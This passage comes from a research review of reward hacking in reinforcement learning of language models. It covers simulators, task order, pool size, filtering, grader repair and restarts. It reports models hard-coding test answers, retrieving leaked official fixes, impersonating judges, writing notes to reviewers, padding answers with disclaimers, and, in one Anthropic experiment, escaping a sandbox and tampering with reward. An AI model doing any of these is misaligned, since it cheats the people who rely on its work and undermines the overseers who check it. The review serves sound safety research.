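Sₜ is the table of probabilities at step t, and Bₜ is the batch of rollouts at that step. The multiplicative term α strengthens or weakens the model's existing tendencies on a problem, and the additive term β introduces new changes. Both terms depend on what happened on all the problems in the batch, so a rewarded exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on a problem outside the batch.

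In practice the simulator applies the update to log-odds. Each problem keeps its measured starting rates, and training adds an offset to them. Suppose a problem starts with 5% correct rollouts and 0.1% exploits. If the offset for exploits reaches 3 while the one for correct answers stays at zero, the exploit rate rises to about 2%. At an offset of 7, the exploit rate is about 52%. All offsets start at zero, so the multiplicative term is zero at first and only the additive term can change them.

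The simulator estimates the strength of these effects from real runs. Estimating a separate effect for each pair of 992 problems would take close to a million numbers, so the simulator gives each problem two short lists of numbers, one for how the problem influences others and one for how others influence it.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model with one random order, then predicted the median onset for the eight 4B recipes. The average error was 11.3%, about half the error from using five real runs of the recipe itself. Both averages are probably too low because of one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. Both methods predicted its onset exactly, most likely because none of its runs reached the halfway mark and all of them were assigned the last step as their onset. Without that recipe, the average error would be 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five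 real runs.

The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the method saves compute when a developer wants to compare many recipes. But it works only for problems that appeared in the fitted runs, so it can't predict the effect of adding new ones. Once a run is under way, the model's internal activity may provide a warning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that internal signs of reasoning about exploits appear before sustained exploitation and help forecast its onset.

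### Problem order and the number of rollouts

The recipes included four ordinary ways to order the problems: at random, most exploitable first, most exploitable last, and easiest first. Many developers train on easy problems first because it can help a model learn. In these runs, the onset came earlier with that order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that it leaves the hard problems until late in the run, where few correct rollouts compete with the exploit. This explanation is consistent with a lone exploit getting a larger advantage when honest attempts fail.

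Measuring onset by the exploit rate in the current batch may exaggerate the effect of task order, because changing the order also changes which problems are measured. The same policy might exploit 55% of the time on a batch of hard problems and 40% on a mixed one. Testing every checkpoint on the same fixed set of problems would show how much of the difference comes from learning.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to look for safer task orders. They simulated several candidates, picked four hand-designed orders with late predicted onsets, and trained the real model with them. On the same problems, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with the four ordinary orders. The model also solved 4.7% more problems honestly before the onset. Since the ordinary orders included the easiest-first order, the improvement over a random order alone could be smaller. Still, such a large effect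 means that pool size and the number of passes can't determine the onset by themselves.

Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 brought the onset forward. With more rollouts, a rare exploit is more likely to appear at each visit to a problem, but the change also multiplied the total number of attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* varied group size while keeping that total fixed. In its puzzle world, a small model has to learn a rare but useful action, switching to a second tool after the usual one has failed. When 102,400 attempts were divided into groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs learned the action, but in groups of 256, only 1 of 10 did. One success is enough for a group to push the policy towards the new action, and further successes in the same group add little. If exploits behave in the same way, larger groups bring the onset forward only when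 they add attempts, and would delay it if the total stayed fixed.

### Exploits that spread from one problem to others

SimHack's additive term also gives an estimate of how far an exploit on each problem encourages exploits elsewhere. In the runs that asked for minimalist code, the problem with the strongest estimated effect asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. One rollout for it simply stored the answers to the three examples. In condensed form, the program was:

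```python
def color_the_grid(m, n):
    answers = {(1, 1): 3, (1, 2): 6, (5, 5): 580986}
    return answers.get((m, n), 0)
```

A rollout for the second-ranked problem, which asks for a minimum number of steps, returned 0 for an input of 1 and otherwise returned the input unchanged.

Early in training, most programs that passed only the examples were flawed attempts at a real solution. Obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but it came to dominate. A likely reason is that hard-coding works on many problems, while a flawed algorithm usually fits only the problem it was written for. The ranking of problems is less certain because it comes from the simulator's fitted numbers. Deng and colleagues report no run that left out the top-ranked problems to check whether the onset moved.

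This kind of spread undermines the main argument for large pools, that the policy rarely returns to a task where it has found an exploit. If storing the answers to one task makes the policy more likely to store answers in general, the next task can reinforce the habit even if the policy never sees the first one again.

Other problems can also work against an exploit. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested both effects in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model answered 64 multiplication questions, and for each one the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer but kept the grader's overall error rate constant.

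Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the model's answers that the grader would accept were wrong. Training cut this proportion to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer. When all 64 questions shared one wrong answer, the proportion ended at 16.0%, and the model's true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. The 16.0% figure is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference was much clearer at three times the learning rate, where the proportion rose by 60 percentage points with the shared wrong answer and fell by about 10 with separate ones.

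The explanation is that all the questions train the same parameters. Each question that accepts a wrong answer makes the model likelier to give it everywhere, and each question that rejects it makes the model less likely to. Li and colleagues derive an approximate condition for this part of the update. A wrong answer gains ground when

share of the model's tendency to give it that falls on accepting questions > current pass rate

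If the policy passes half of the questions, a wrong answer that it gives equally often on every question becomes more common only if the grader accepts it on more than half of them. The pass rate rises during training, so the same wrong answer can become more common at first and less common later. As a check, Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, so that a wrong answer learned on one question could not spread to others. The number of questions that shared a wrong answer then made almost no difference.

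Pools of 16 and 64 questions gave final results within 4.5 percentage points of each other when the grader accepted a wrong answer on the same share of questions in each. So for exploits that spread, the proportion of tasks with the flaw seems to matter more than the size of the pool. Enlarging a pool would help if the new tasks penalize the exploit, but would do little if the same proportion of them have the flaw.

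The model is very small, and its designers planted the wrong answers by supervised training. The suppression also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest settings, even wrong answers that worked on a single question became more common in all ten runs. Every step used every question, so training visited tasks in both pools equally often, and the comparison does not test the effect of repetition.

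### Rare words as planted exploits

Researchers can control an exploit's rarity more easily when they choose the exploit themselves. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026) describes runs that rewarded Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for using a particular word, without telling the model. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 outputs per step. In the first set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

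| Rewarded word | Outputs with the word before training | Steps until half of outputs had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Even the rarest word, "Tuesday", came to appear in nearly half of the outputs. At its starting rate, it would appear about once every five steps. The exploit in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs started at almost the same rate per step and took over after a similar time. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and tasks are so different, but both results show that an exploit almost absent at first can take over within about 100 steps.

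Above a starting rate of 1%, each doubling of the rate saved three to five steps, as one would expect if a word's rate grows exponentially once it appears in every batch. Prime Intellect says the relationship flattens below 1%, because finding the first examples takes most of the time. If anything, the figures in the table suggest that it steepens. "Ocean" was 3.3 times rarer than "midnight" and took 2.4 times as long, and "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long. This is closer to the inverse relationship that Lyu and colleagues found for junk answers.

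The rates for the rarest words are too imprecise to settle this. All six starting rates are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 sampled outputs, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. The true rate for "Tuesday" could easily be several times higher or lower. The words also differed in how well they suit a forest story. Training on "Tuesday" changed other parts of the stories, including a rise of 20 percentage points in the share that mentioned iron, while "copper" fitted in with almost no other change.

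### When the honest reward stops improving

In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that also had to meet visible requirements, such as a set number of sentences or no commas. The total reward was

(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

where w is the weight on the planted word. The runs differed in how hard the visible reward was to earn.

| Visible reward | Its course during training | Steps until half of outputs had "silver" |
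|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | at the maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | at the maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The planted word spread fastest when the visible reward was out of reach or already at its maximum. In both cases, nearly all outputs earn the same visible reward, so only the planted word distinguishes higher-scoring outputs from lower-scoring ones. Under standard GRPO, a small bonus would then work as well as a large one, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the bonus's size.

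The post gives a single figure for each setting, and results varied between the runs by Deng and colleagues, so a small difference, such as 51 versus 58 steps, could be chance. The larger difference between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing.

The result for easy tasks differs from that of Lyu and colleagues, whose junk answers never took hold on easy problems, because the two exploits are rewarded differently. A junk answer earns the same reward as a correct one, so it gains little on a problem that the policy usually solves. The planted word earns a bonus on top of the honest reward, so it is the only way to raise the total once the honest reward is at its maximum. Easy tasks should therefore protect against exploits that replace an honest solution, but not against those that add to it, such as a writing style that a grader happens to favour.

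Attempts to discourage the word "silver" sometimes backfired. When Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", the word spread more, apparently because the rule made the visible reward harder to raise. An instruction not to write about metals brought the takeover forward from step 64 to step 41 in the 1B model, and from 66 to 53 in a 3B model. The instruction may have made related words more likely just by mentioning metals.

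### Direct tests of pool size and repetition

No published experiment seems to report the onset step for several pool sizes with everything else fixed. The closest is in an appendix to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), where a Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution without an answer key. On the full pool, the trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through the run, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate.

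Kenton and colleagues then repeated the training on a random 20% of the problems with the other settings unchanged, so the policy would have trained on each problem about five times as often. The same developments happened faster. Training reward rose more quickly, and accuracy on held-out problems was worse than with the full pool. They conclude that smaller datasets lead to faster reward hacking.

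The evidence for an earlier onset is less direct than the conclusion implies. The appendix shows curves for reward, accuracy and the judge's reliability, but it doesn't give onset steps or the number of problems in either pool. After an initial period, reward on held-out problems rose more slowly than with the full pool, so some of the faster rise in training reward must be specific to the training problems. The policy may partly have learned what earned reward from the judge on particular problems.

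A second comparison in the same appendix helps explain the result. When the reward came from correct final answers instead of the judge, shrinking the pool produced a much larger gap between performance on training and held-out problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. A small pool would then hinder learning to solve problems honestly more than it hinders learning the exploit. This could indirectly make a shared exploit appear earlier, because the policy would have weaker honest strategies to use instead, even though it can discover the exploit equally well in a pool of any size.

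*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tests the effect of repetition most directly, though it studies a useful action rather than an exploit. Only 1 of 10 runs learned to switch tools when trained on 400 puzzles once each, but all 10 learned to when trained on the same puzzles eight times each. The extra training steps were not the cause, because with 1,600 unrepeated puzzles, 6 of 10 runs learned to switch, and spreading those puzzles over four times as many steps did not change that result.

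Whether the model learned the new action depended on how many groups were expected to contain a success with it. The chance of learning it was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. A repeated puzzle counted as a new group, and repetition helped even more than this count predicts. The new action worked on many puzzles, much as a shared exploit does, so the result suggests that repeating tasks and adding new ones would both give a model more chances to learn such an exploit.

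The same count gives a plausible result for Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs. At the exploit's starting rate of 0.09%, about 1.4% of groups of 16 would contain it, or about 46 groups in 200 steps. That is above the threshold of 35, so the exploit would have somewhat better than even odds of taking over, and it did take over in every run without countermeasures. The agreement is only rough because the threshold depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the model.

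*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) offers weaker evidence from training on a learned model of human preferences. Its researchers extended training from one epoch to two for the three best methods they had tested. With two of these methods, the policy's win rate against other models' responses fell during the second epoch, a sign of over-optimization. But the second epoch both repeated the prompts and doubled the length of training, so a longer run on new prompts might have produced the same decline.

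A clean test would be to train models on pools of different sizes for the same number of steps, with the same share of flawed tasks, and score every checkpoint on one fixed set of problems. Some of the data may already exist, since the runs that Deng and colleagues plan to release include some on subsets of the 992 problems, but their paper does not compare the onset across subset sizes.

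## Replacing, generating and repairing tasks during training

During a run, developers can change the task pool by generating new problems, skipping tasks the policy currently learns nothing from, or repairing faulty tasks and graders. These changes work against different exploits, and skipping tasks can even make some exploits more likely.

| Problem | Generating new tasks | Filtering by pass rate | Repairing tasks or graders |
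|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answers | Prevents recall if enough different problems are possible | Can encourage recall, since the remaining tasks return sooner | Corrects wrong keys but does not stop recall |
| Flaws in one task's tests | Leaves few return visits to any one flawed task | Can bring a flawed task back more often | Removes the reward for known flaws |
| Flaws in a shared grader | Little effect, since new tasks use the same grader | Little effect | Removes the reward on every task with that grader |
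| Habits already learned | Little effect unless the new tasks penalize them | Little effect | Habits can persist |

### Problems from a generator

*RLVE* trains language models on 400 environments, each of which can generate new problems indefinitely. An environment consists of a prompt template, a generator that fills in the template at a chosen level of difficulty, and a program that checks the answer. The sorting environment generates a list of numbers, and its checker sorts the list and compares the result with the policy's answer. In the calculus environment, the generator picks a function and differentiates it, and the policy has to find an antiderivative of the result. The checker only has to differentiate the policy's answer, which is much easier than integrating.

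Each environment starts at level 0 and adjusts its own difficulty. For every new problem, the software picks a level at random from a range of at most four levels. It tracks the policy's pass rate at the highest level in the range. After at least 128 rollouts at that level (8 problems with 16 rollouts each), it adds a harder level if the policy passed at least 90% of them, then restarts the count. In the sorting environment, lists grow from 3 numbers at level 0 to about 20 at level 20.

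To test whether this adjustment matters, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on sorting and multiplication. Some runs used adaptive difficulty, and others drew levels from a fixed range of 0 to 1, 0 to 20 or 0 to 100. The team measured the effective prompt ratio, the share of problems whose rollouts don't all earn the same reward. With a low fixed range, the ratio eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With a range too hard for the policy to master, the ratio stayed above zero but well below that of the adaptive runs. On new problems from levels 0 to 19, the adaptive runs did at least as well as runs trained on almost exactly those levels.

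Another comparison trained models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. The single environment was multiplication, and each larger set included all the smaller ones. For all four models tested, every increase improved accuracy on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments. A wider range of problems therefore helped even though multiplication alone could supply as many new problems as the run needed.

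The team also continued training ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on a fixed set of about 136,000 problems. About 1,100 GPU-hours on all 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while 3,600 GPU-hours of further training on the original problems raised it by only 0.49. In a test with a different starting model, training on the environments gave scores about 2 points higher than training on DeepMath-103K, a fixed set of about 103,000 mathematics problems.

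Neither result isolates the benefit of never repeating a problem, because the generated tasks were also of a different kind from the fixed ones. For example, DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics, while the benchmarks also cover code and logic. The two runs scored about the same on the AIME mathematics competition.

### What new problems can and cannot prevent

Generating new problems makes memorized answers useless only if the generator can produce many different ones. One environment in *RLVE* gives the policy a permutation and asks how many later permutations in dictionary order have a certain property. At level 0 the permutations have three elements, so there are only six possible problems. The policy must attempt at least eight problems before the level can rise, so some must repeat. The number of possible problems then grows to 24 at level 1, 120 at level 2 and 720 at level 3, which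 makes memorizing the answers less practical.

An environment can also get stuck at a low level. In joint training on 256 environments, the highest level reached by step 400 ranged from 0 to 12. By then the software had drawn at least 200 problems per environment on average. In an environment with only six possible problems, each would have come up about 33 times.

A flaw in a checker recurs in every problem that its environment generates. The permutation checker gives partial credit by taking the correct count and the policy's answer, dividing the smaller by the larger, and raising the result to the tenth power. If the correct count is 100, an answer of 97 earns 0.74 and an answer of 80 earns 0.11. A policy that learned to estimate counts closely could earn most of the reward on new problems without solving them. The label lists in the Darmstadt experiment are an observed case of the same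 limitation.

Using many environments gives more protection, provided that their checkers have different flaws. With 400 environments drawn equally often, a flaw in one checker affects 0.25% of problems. If learning to exploit that flaw also changed the policy's behaviour elsewhere, the other 399 environments would not reward the change. In the small model that Li and colleagues studied, this lack of reward was enough to suppress a wrong answer that was marked correct on only a few questions. Using many environments would not protect against a bug in code they all share, such as a routine for extracting the final answer.

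Reliable environments are also hard to mass-produce. The team tried having leading language models write them but struggled to get unambiguous prompts and checkers that could handle varied outputs, so people built all 400 environments.

Adaptive difficulty could make a checker flaw worse. The software raises the difficulty when the pass rate reaches 90%, even if the policy is passing by using an exploit. An exploit that works at every level would therefore take the policy to ever harder problems, where honest attempts would mostly fail and the exploit's advantage would grow. Developers could watch for this by checking any environment whose level rises much faster than the others.

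### Filtering and the effective pool

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, includes a filter called dynamic sampling. Like the Olmo 3 system, it discards tasks on which every rollout earned the same reward and draws more until the batch is full. The discarded tasks stay in the pool, but at any given time only some of the pool contributes to training. If the effective prompt ratio is steady,

training visits per contributing task = steps × tasks per step ÷ (pool size × effective prompt ratio)

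In the earlier illustration, a run of 2,000 steps with 16 tasks per step used each of 10,000 tasks 3.2 times on average. If only 20% of those tasks produce mixed results, then with dynamic sampling each of these 2,000 tasks contributes to 16 updates on average, as if the pool were a fifth of its nominal size.

Dynamic sampling also gives the policy more chances to find exploits on tasks that it never solves. To fill a batch of 16 tasks, the software has to try about 80 per step, so it visits each task in the pool 16 times instead of 3.2. If an exploit has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each rollout on a flawed task, the chance that it appears at least once rises from 5% to 23%. The filter then keeps the visit in which the exploit succeeded and discards those in which every rollout failed.

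Removing unsolved tasks permanently would prevent this, but would also discard tasks that the policy might later learn to solve. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise. They trained 27-billion-parameter models on a mixture of software and office tasks. In one part of the mixture, CodeWorld, an agent has to add features to existing software. A screening model attempted each of CodeWorld's 3,104 usable tasks eight times. It never solved 2,566, always solved 74 and sometimes solved 464, so only about 15% of the tasks would have given a training signal at first.

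Zhang and colleagues reserve separate shares of training for tasks that the policy has never solved and tasks that it has solved at least once. In a test on CodeWorld, the second group contained 537 of 3,096 tasks and received 75% of the visits. Each of those tasks therefore came up about 4.3 times as often as it would have under uniform sampling. Within this group, the chance of choosing a task is proportional to

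w = exp(−(p − 0.25)² ÷ (2 × 0.25²))

where p is its pass rate at the last visit. A task that the policy solved in 2 of 8 attempts has the highest weight, 1. One success in 8 gives a weight of 0.88, and eight in 8 give 0.011.

This rule is meant to turn occasional successes into reliable skills, but a newly found exploit on a hard task also registers as an occasional success. If one rollout in eight passes by printing a constant, the scheduler is about 80 times as likely to sample that task again as one the policy has mastered. Checking a task's first successful rollout before raising its priority would reduce the risk of reinforcing an exploit.

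The benefit of the schedule is also uncertain. After 25 steps with the new schedule, the model passed 42.9% of tests on a related benchmark, compared with 39.8% under uniform sampling, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.2 to 8.5 points. In that time, the model solved 33 previously unsolved tasks under uniform sampling and 15 under the new schedule.

### Solved tasks that are lost again

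Filtering out solved tasks relies on the assumption that the policy will keep solving them. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tested this assumption with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. They call a task mastered when every rollout in its group is correct. A mastered task no longer gives a training signal, but updates from other tasks keep changing the policy.

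Of 1,275 later checks on mastered tasks, 269 (about 21%) produced both correct and incorrect rollouts. This figure probably overstates forgetting. If each check used 8 rollouts, the standard number in these experiments, a policy with an unchanging pass rate of 97% would fail at least once in about 22% of checks. Some tasks could therefore have seemed mastered and then forgotten purely by chance.

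Qin and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled test. Starting from one checkpoint, they let the policy practise the same mastered tasks again either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They then compared, at the same training step, how many tasks the policy still solved in all 16 attempts. The delayed group fell further behind the immediate group as the delay grew. The immediate group's extra practice may explain part of the gap, but the result shows that mastery can weaken within tens of steps.

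The proposed remedy, ReMind, keeps a queue of mastered tasks. Each newly mastered task has a 25% chance of joining the queue. Every fifth step, queued tasks replace about 10% of the batch, and the policy generates new rollouts for them. A task leaves the queue if every rollout is correct and otherwise goes to the back. These reviews make up only about 2% of all training tasks, but they raised the average on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.25 to 64.06 with GRPO and from 61.02 to 64.46 with DAPO.

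Reviews of this kind would preserve exploits as well as real solutions. If the policy passes a badly tested task by printing 0, a review would reinforce printing 0 and discourage any genuine attempt that fails. Without the review, the drift that erases skills might have weakened the exploit.

Khatri and colleagues, like Senghaas and colleagues, filter out tasks permanently. This avoids the reinforcement, but developers then can't see which skills the policy has lost. If they occasionally tested the policy on dropped tasks, without training on the results, they would find both lost skills and remaining exploits.

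### Official fixes left in repositories

Many coding tasks come from the history of real software projects. Developers copy a project as it was just before someone fixed a bug, then ask an agent to fix the same bug. A carelessly prepared copy can still contain the official fix, because Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, can keep later versions even after someone resets a project to an earlier one.

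Zhang and colleagues found that agents looked for such leftovers and used them. On a task from the web framework Django, an agent retrieved the fix from Git's history. On a CodeWorld task, another copied the missing code from a folder left behind when the software was built. A third found a parallel copy of the source code, copied from it, and fixed the import errors this caused. In one early training run, agents recovered existing code in 12.33% of all attempts at CodeWorld tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

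Stricter tests, new hidden tests and a completely independent grader would all have accepted the recovered code, because it is the real solution. Testing on new tasks would reveal the problem only if those tasks had no leaked fixes of their own. Searching for leftovers is an exploit shared across tasks, even though each recovered fix solves only one.

The repair therefore had to change the tasks' surroundings. Zhang and colleagues removed the leftover build files, the installed copies of the target projects, the parallel source folders and the history that exposed fixes. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them before grading, in case an agent had changed them.

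### Scripted cheats as a test for graders

Developers can look for flaws before a task enters the pool. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) requires every grader to pass a test before release, in which honest reference solutions must score 1 and scripted cheats must score 0. The scripts run through the same software as a model would. Most of them complete the task honestly and then add one cheat, so a score of 0 shows that the grader caught the cheat rather than rejecting bad work.

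One of the tasks asks an agent to write functions that sort software version numbers and to report truthfully whether the tests pass. A correct program passes 16 of the 17 visible tests and fails the other because that test's reference data contain an error, so the honest report is "failed". The 22 scripted cheats for this task include editing the faulty test, replacing the testing tool with a fake one and claiming a pass without running anything. A second task has 18 more cheats. Each task also has two honest solutions that use different methods, so that the grader can't favour one method.

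When someone finds a new flaw, a cheat that exploits it is added to the scripted cheats, and the corrected task has to pass the gate again. In November 2026, for example, a reviewer noticed that a program could special-case the faulty test's entire list of versions and still earn its reward. Ghosh added a hidden test that sorts the same versions from a different starting order. Trial runs also revealed graders that gave honest work a score of 0.

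The graders use a record of the agent's actions as well as the final result. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, records and cryptographically signs every command the agent runs, network request it makes and forbidden file it opens. In a task about replacing a leaked credential, Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts, usually while searching the whole project for copies of the old credential. A grader that checked only the final result would have missed this. This kind of record could also catch an agent that copies a leftover fix, but only if the designers had listed the relevant files in advance.

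A gate can test only for cheats that someone has thought of, and a trained policy may find others. In 127 attempts across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used no shortcut that a grader rewarded, but Ghosh warns that this doesn't show the graders would withstand a policy trained against them. So few attempts could also easily miss a rare exploit. The LeetCode exploit that Wong and colleagues studied had a starting rate of 0.09%, and at that rate, 127 attempts would have about an 11% chance of including it at least once.

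### Why a repair leaves the habit in place

Repairing a task stops an exploit from earning reward, but doesn't by itself make the policy less likely to try the exploit. When every rollout in a group fails, training on that group leaves this tendency unchanged.

Suppose a policy searches for a leaked fix in 90% of its rollouts and tries to solve the task itself in the other 10%. After the repair, the searches always fail. If the real attempts succeed 50% of the time, 5% of all rollouts earn a reward, and about 56% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success. Training on those groups discourages searching. On a hard task where real attempts succeed only 5% of the time, about 8% of groups contain a success, and the other 92% provide no training signal. Searching would therefore persist longest on hard tasks, where policies also tend to learn exploits.

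A penalty works faster because it gives searching a lower reward than honest failure. If the grader deducts points for every search, rewards differ within any group that contains both kinds of attempt. In this example, about 81% of groups do, even if no attempt solves the task. But the developers then need a reliable way to detect searches, and removing the leaked fix doesn't provide one.

A habit can also survive because it does not lower the reward. An agent that searches briefly, finds nothing and then solves the task honestly still earns full reward, and the update reinforces the search along with the solution.

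*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides some evidence that such habits persist. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from large open-source projects, after removing every later version of the code and blocking internet access. Nearly all the models still searched for the official fix on some tasks, more often on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was the main exception.

Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers and kept using it after the leaks were gone. That is plausible, but he did not observe any model's training or compare one model before and after a repair. A capable agent that is stuck might also think of searching for the answer without ever having been rewarded for it. The X-Coder model's hard-coding similarly continued on benchmark problems where it earned almost nothing.

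### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

Developers can remove a learned habit by returning to a version of the model saved before the habit developed. Zhang and colleagues did this three times in one run. A language model helped grade their office tasks, but it was too lenient about malformed commands. At step 93, one attempt received full reward although the software had rejected 90 of its commands over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office attempts used for training contained rejected commands, and the reward soon collapsed.

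| Problem | Restarted from | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse ending at step 97 | Step 70 | Penalty of 0.1 for each malformed command | Reward fell again at step 146 |
| Decline at step 146 | Step 130 | Limit of 50 turns instead of 150, and half as much text | Collapse at step 187 |
| Collapse at step 187 | Step 170 | First malformed command ends the attempt with zero reward | Stable until at least step 270 |

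The malformed commands did not help the policy earn reward, so they were more a fault that the judge didn't penalize than an exploit. The problem returned 76 and 57 steps after the first two restarts, so going back to an earlier checkpoint isn't enough if the repair is too weak. Because every repair came with a restart, it's unclear from this run whether the last change would have corrected the policy without one.

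Choosing a checkpoint to resume from is difficult because an exploit may start to spread long before anyone notices it. If its rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%, a check of 100 rollouts has about a 37% chance of finding no examples. Training resumed from that checkpoint would begin with the exploit ten times as common as it was at the start. If the grader flaw isn't fully repaired, the exploit could return after much less training than it first took to emerge.

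### Repairs that fall behind

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a restart at a much larger scale. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traces this to other tasks whose prompts did include one. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. The company resumed training from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began and changed the environments responsible.

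Correcting only the original tasks might not have stopped the policy from writing notes to the reviewer. By the time Anthropic noticed the notes, the policy had started writing them on tasks without flaws too. On those tasks, a grader that ignored comments would not have penalized the notes.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide each flagged case, and staff could not keep up with filtering or fixing new exploits and configuration errors. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and readmitted them only after repair and a new review.

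Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary. Other faults went undetected. In a later report on security incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

This affects how fast a pool should grow. Suppose a team adds 100 environments a week, of which 10 are faulty, and can repair 8 a week. After ten weeks, it has a backlog of 20 faulty environments. If the team doubles its output without adding reviewers, the backlog after ten weeks is 120. With more tasks in the pool, the policy visits each flawed one less often, but the share of faulty tasks rises from 2% to 6%, and that share may matter more for exploits that spread between tasks. Keeping new environments out of training until they pass review would prevent the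 policy from training on the backlog, but would make the pool smaller.

To study the effects of unrepaired tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had not behaved as badly before this training, so the exploitable tasks were probably the cause. But because every task was exploitable, the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few such tasks would do among thousands of sound ones.
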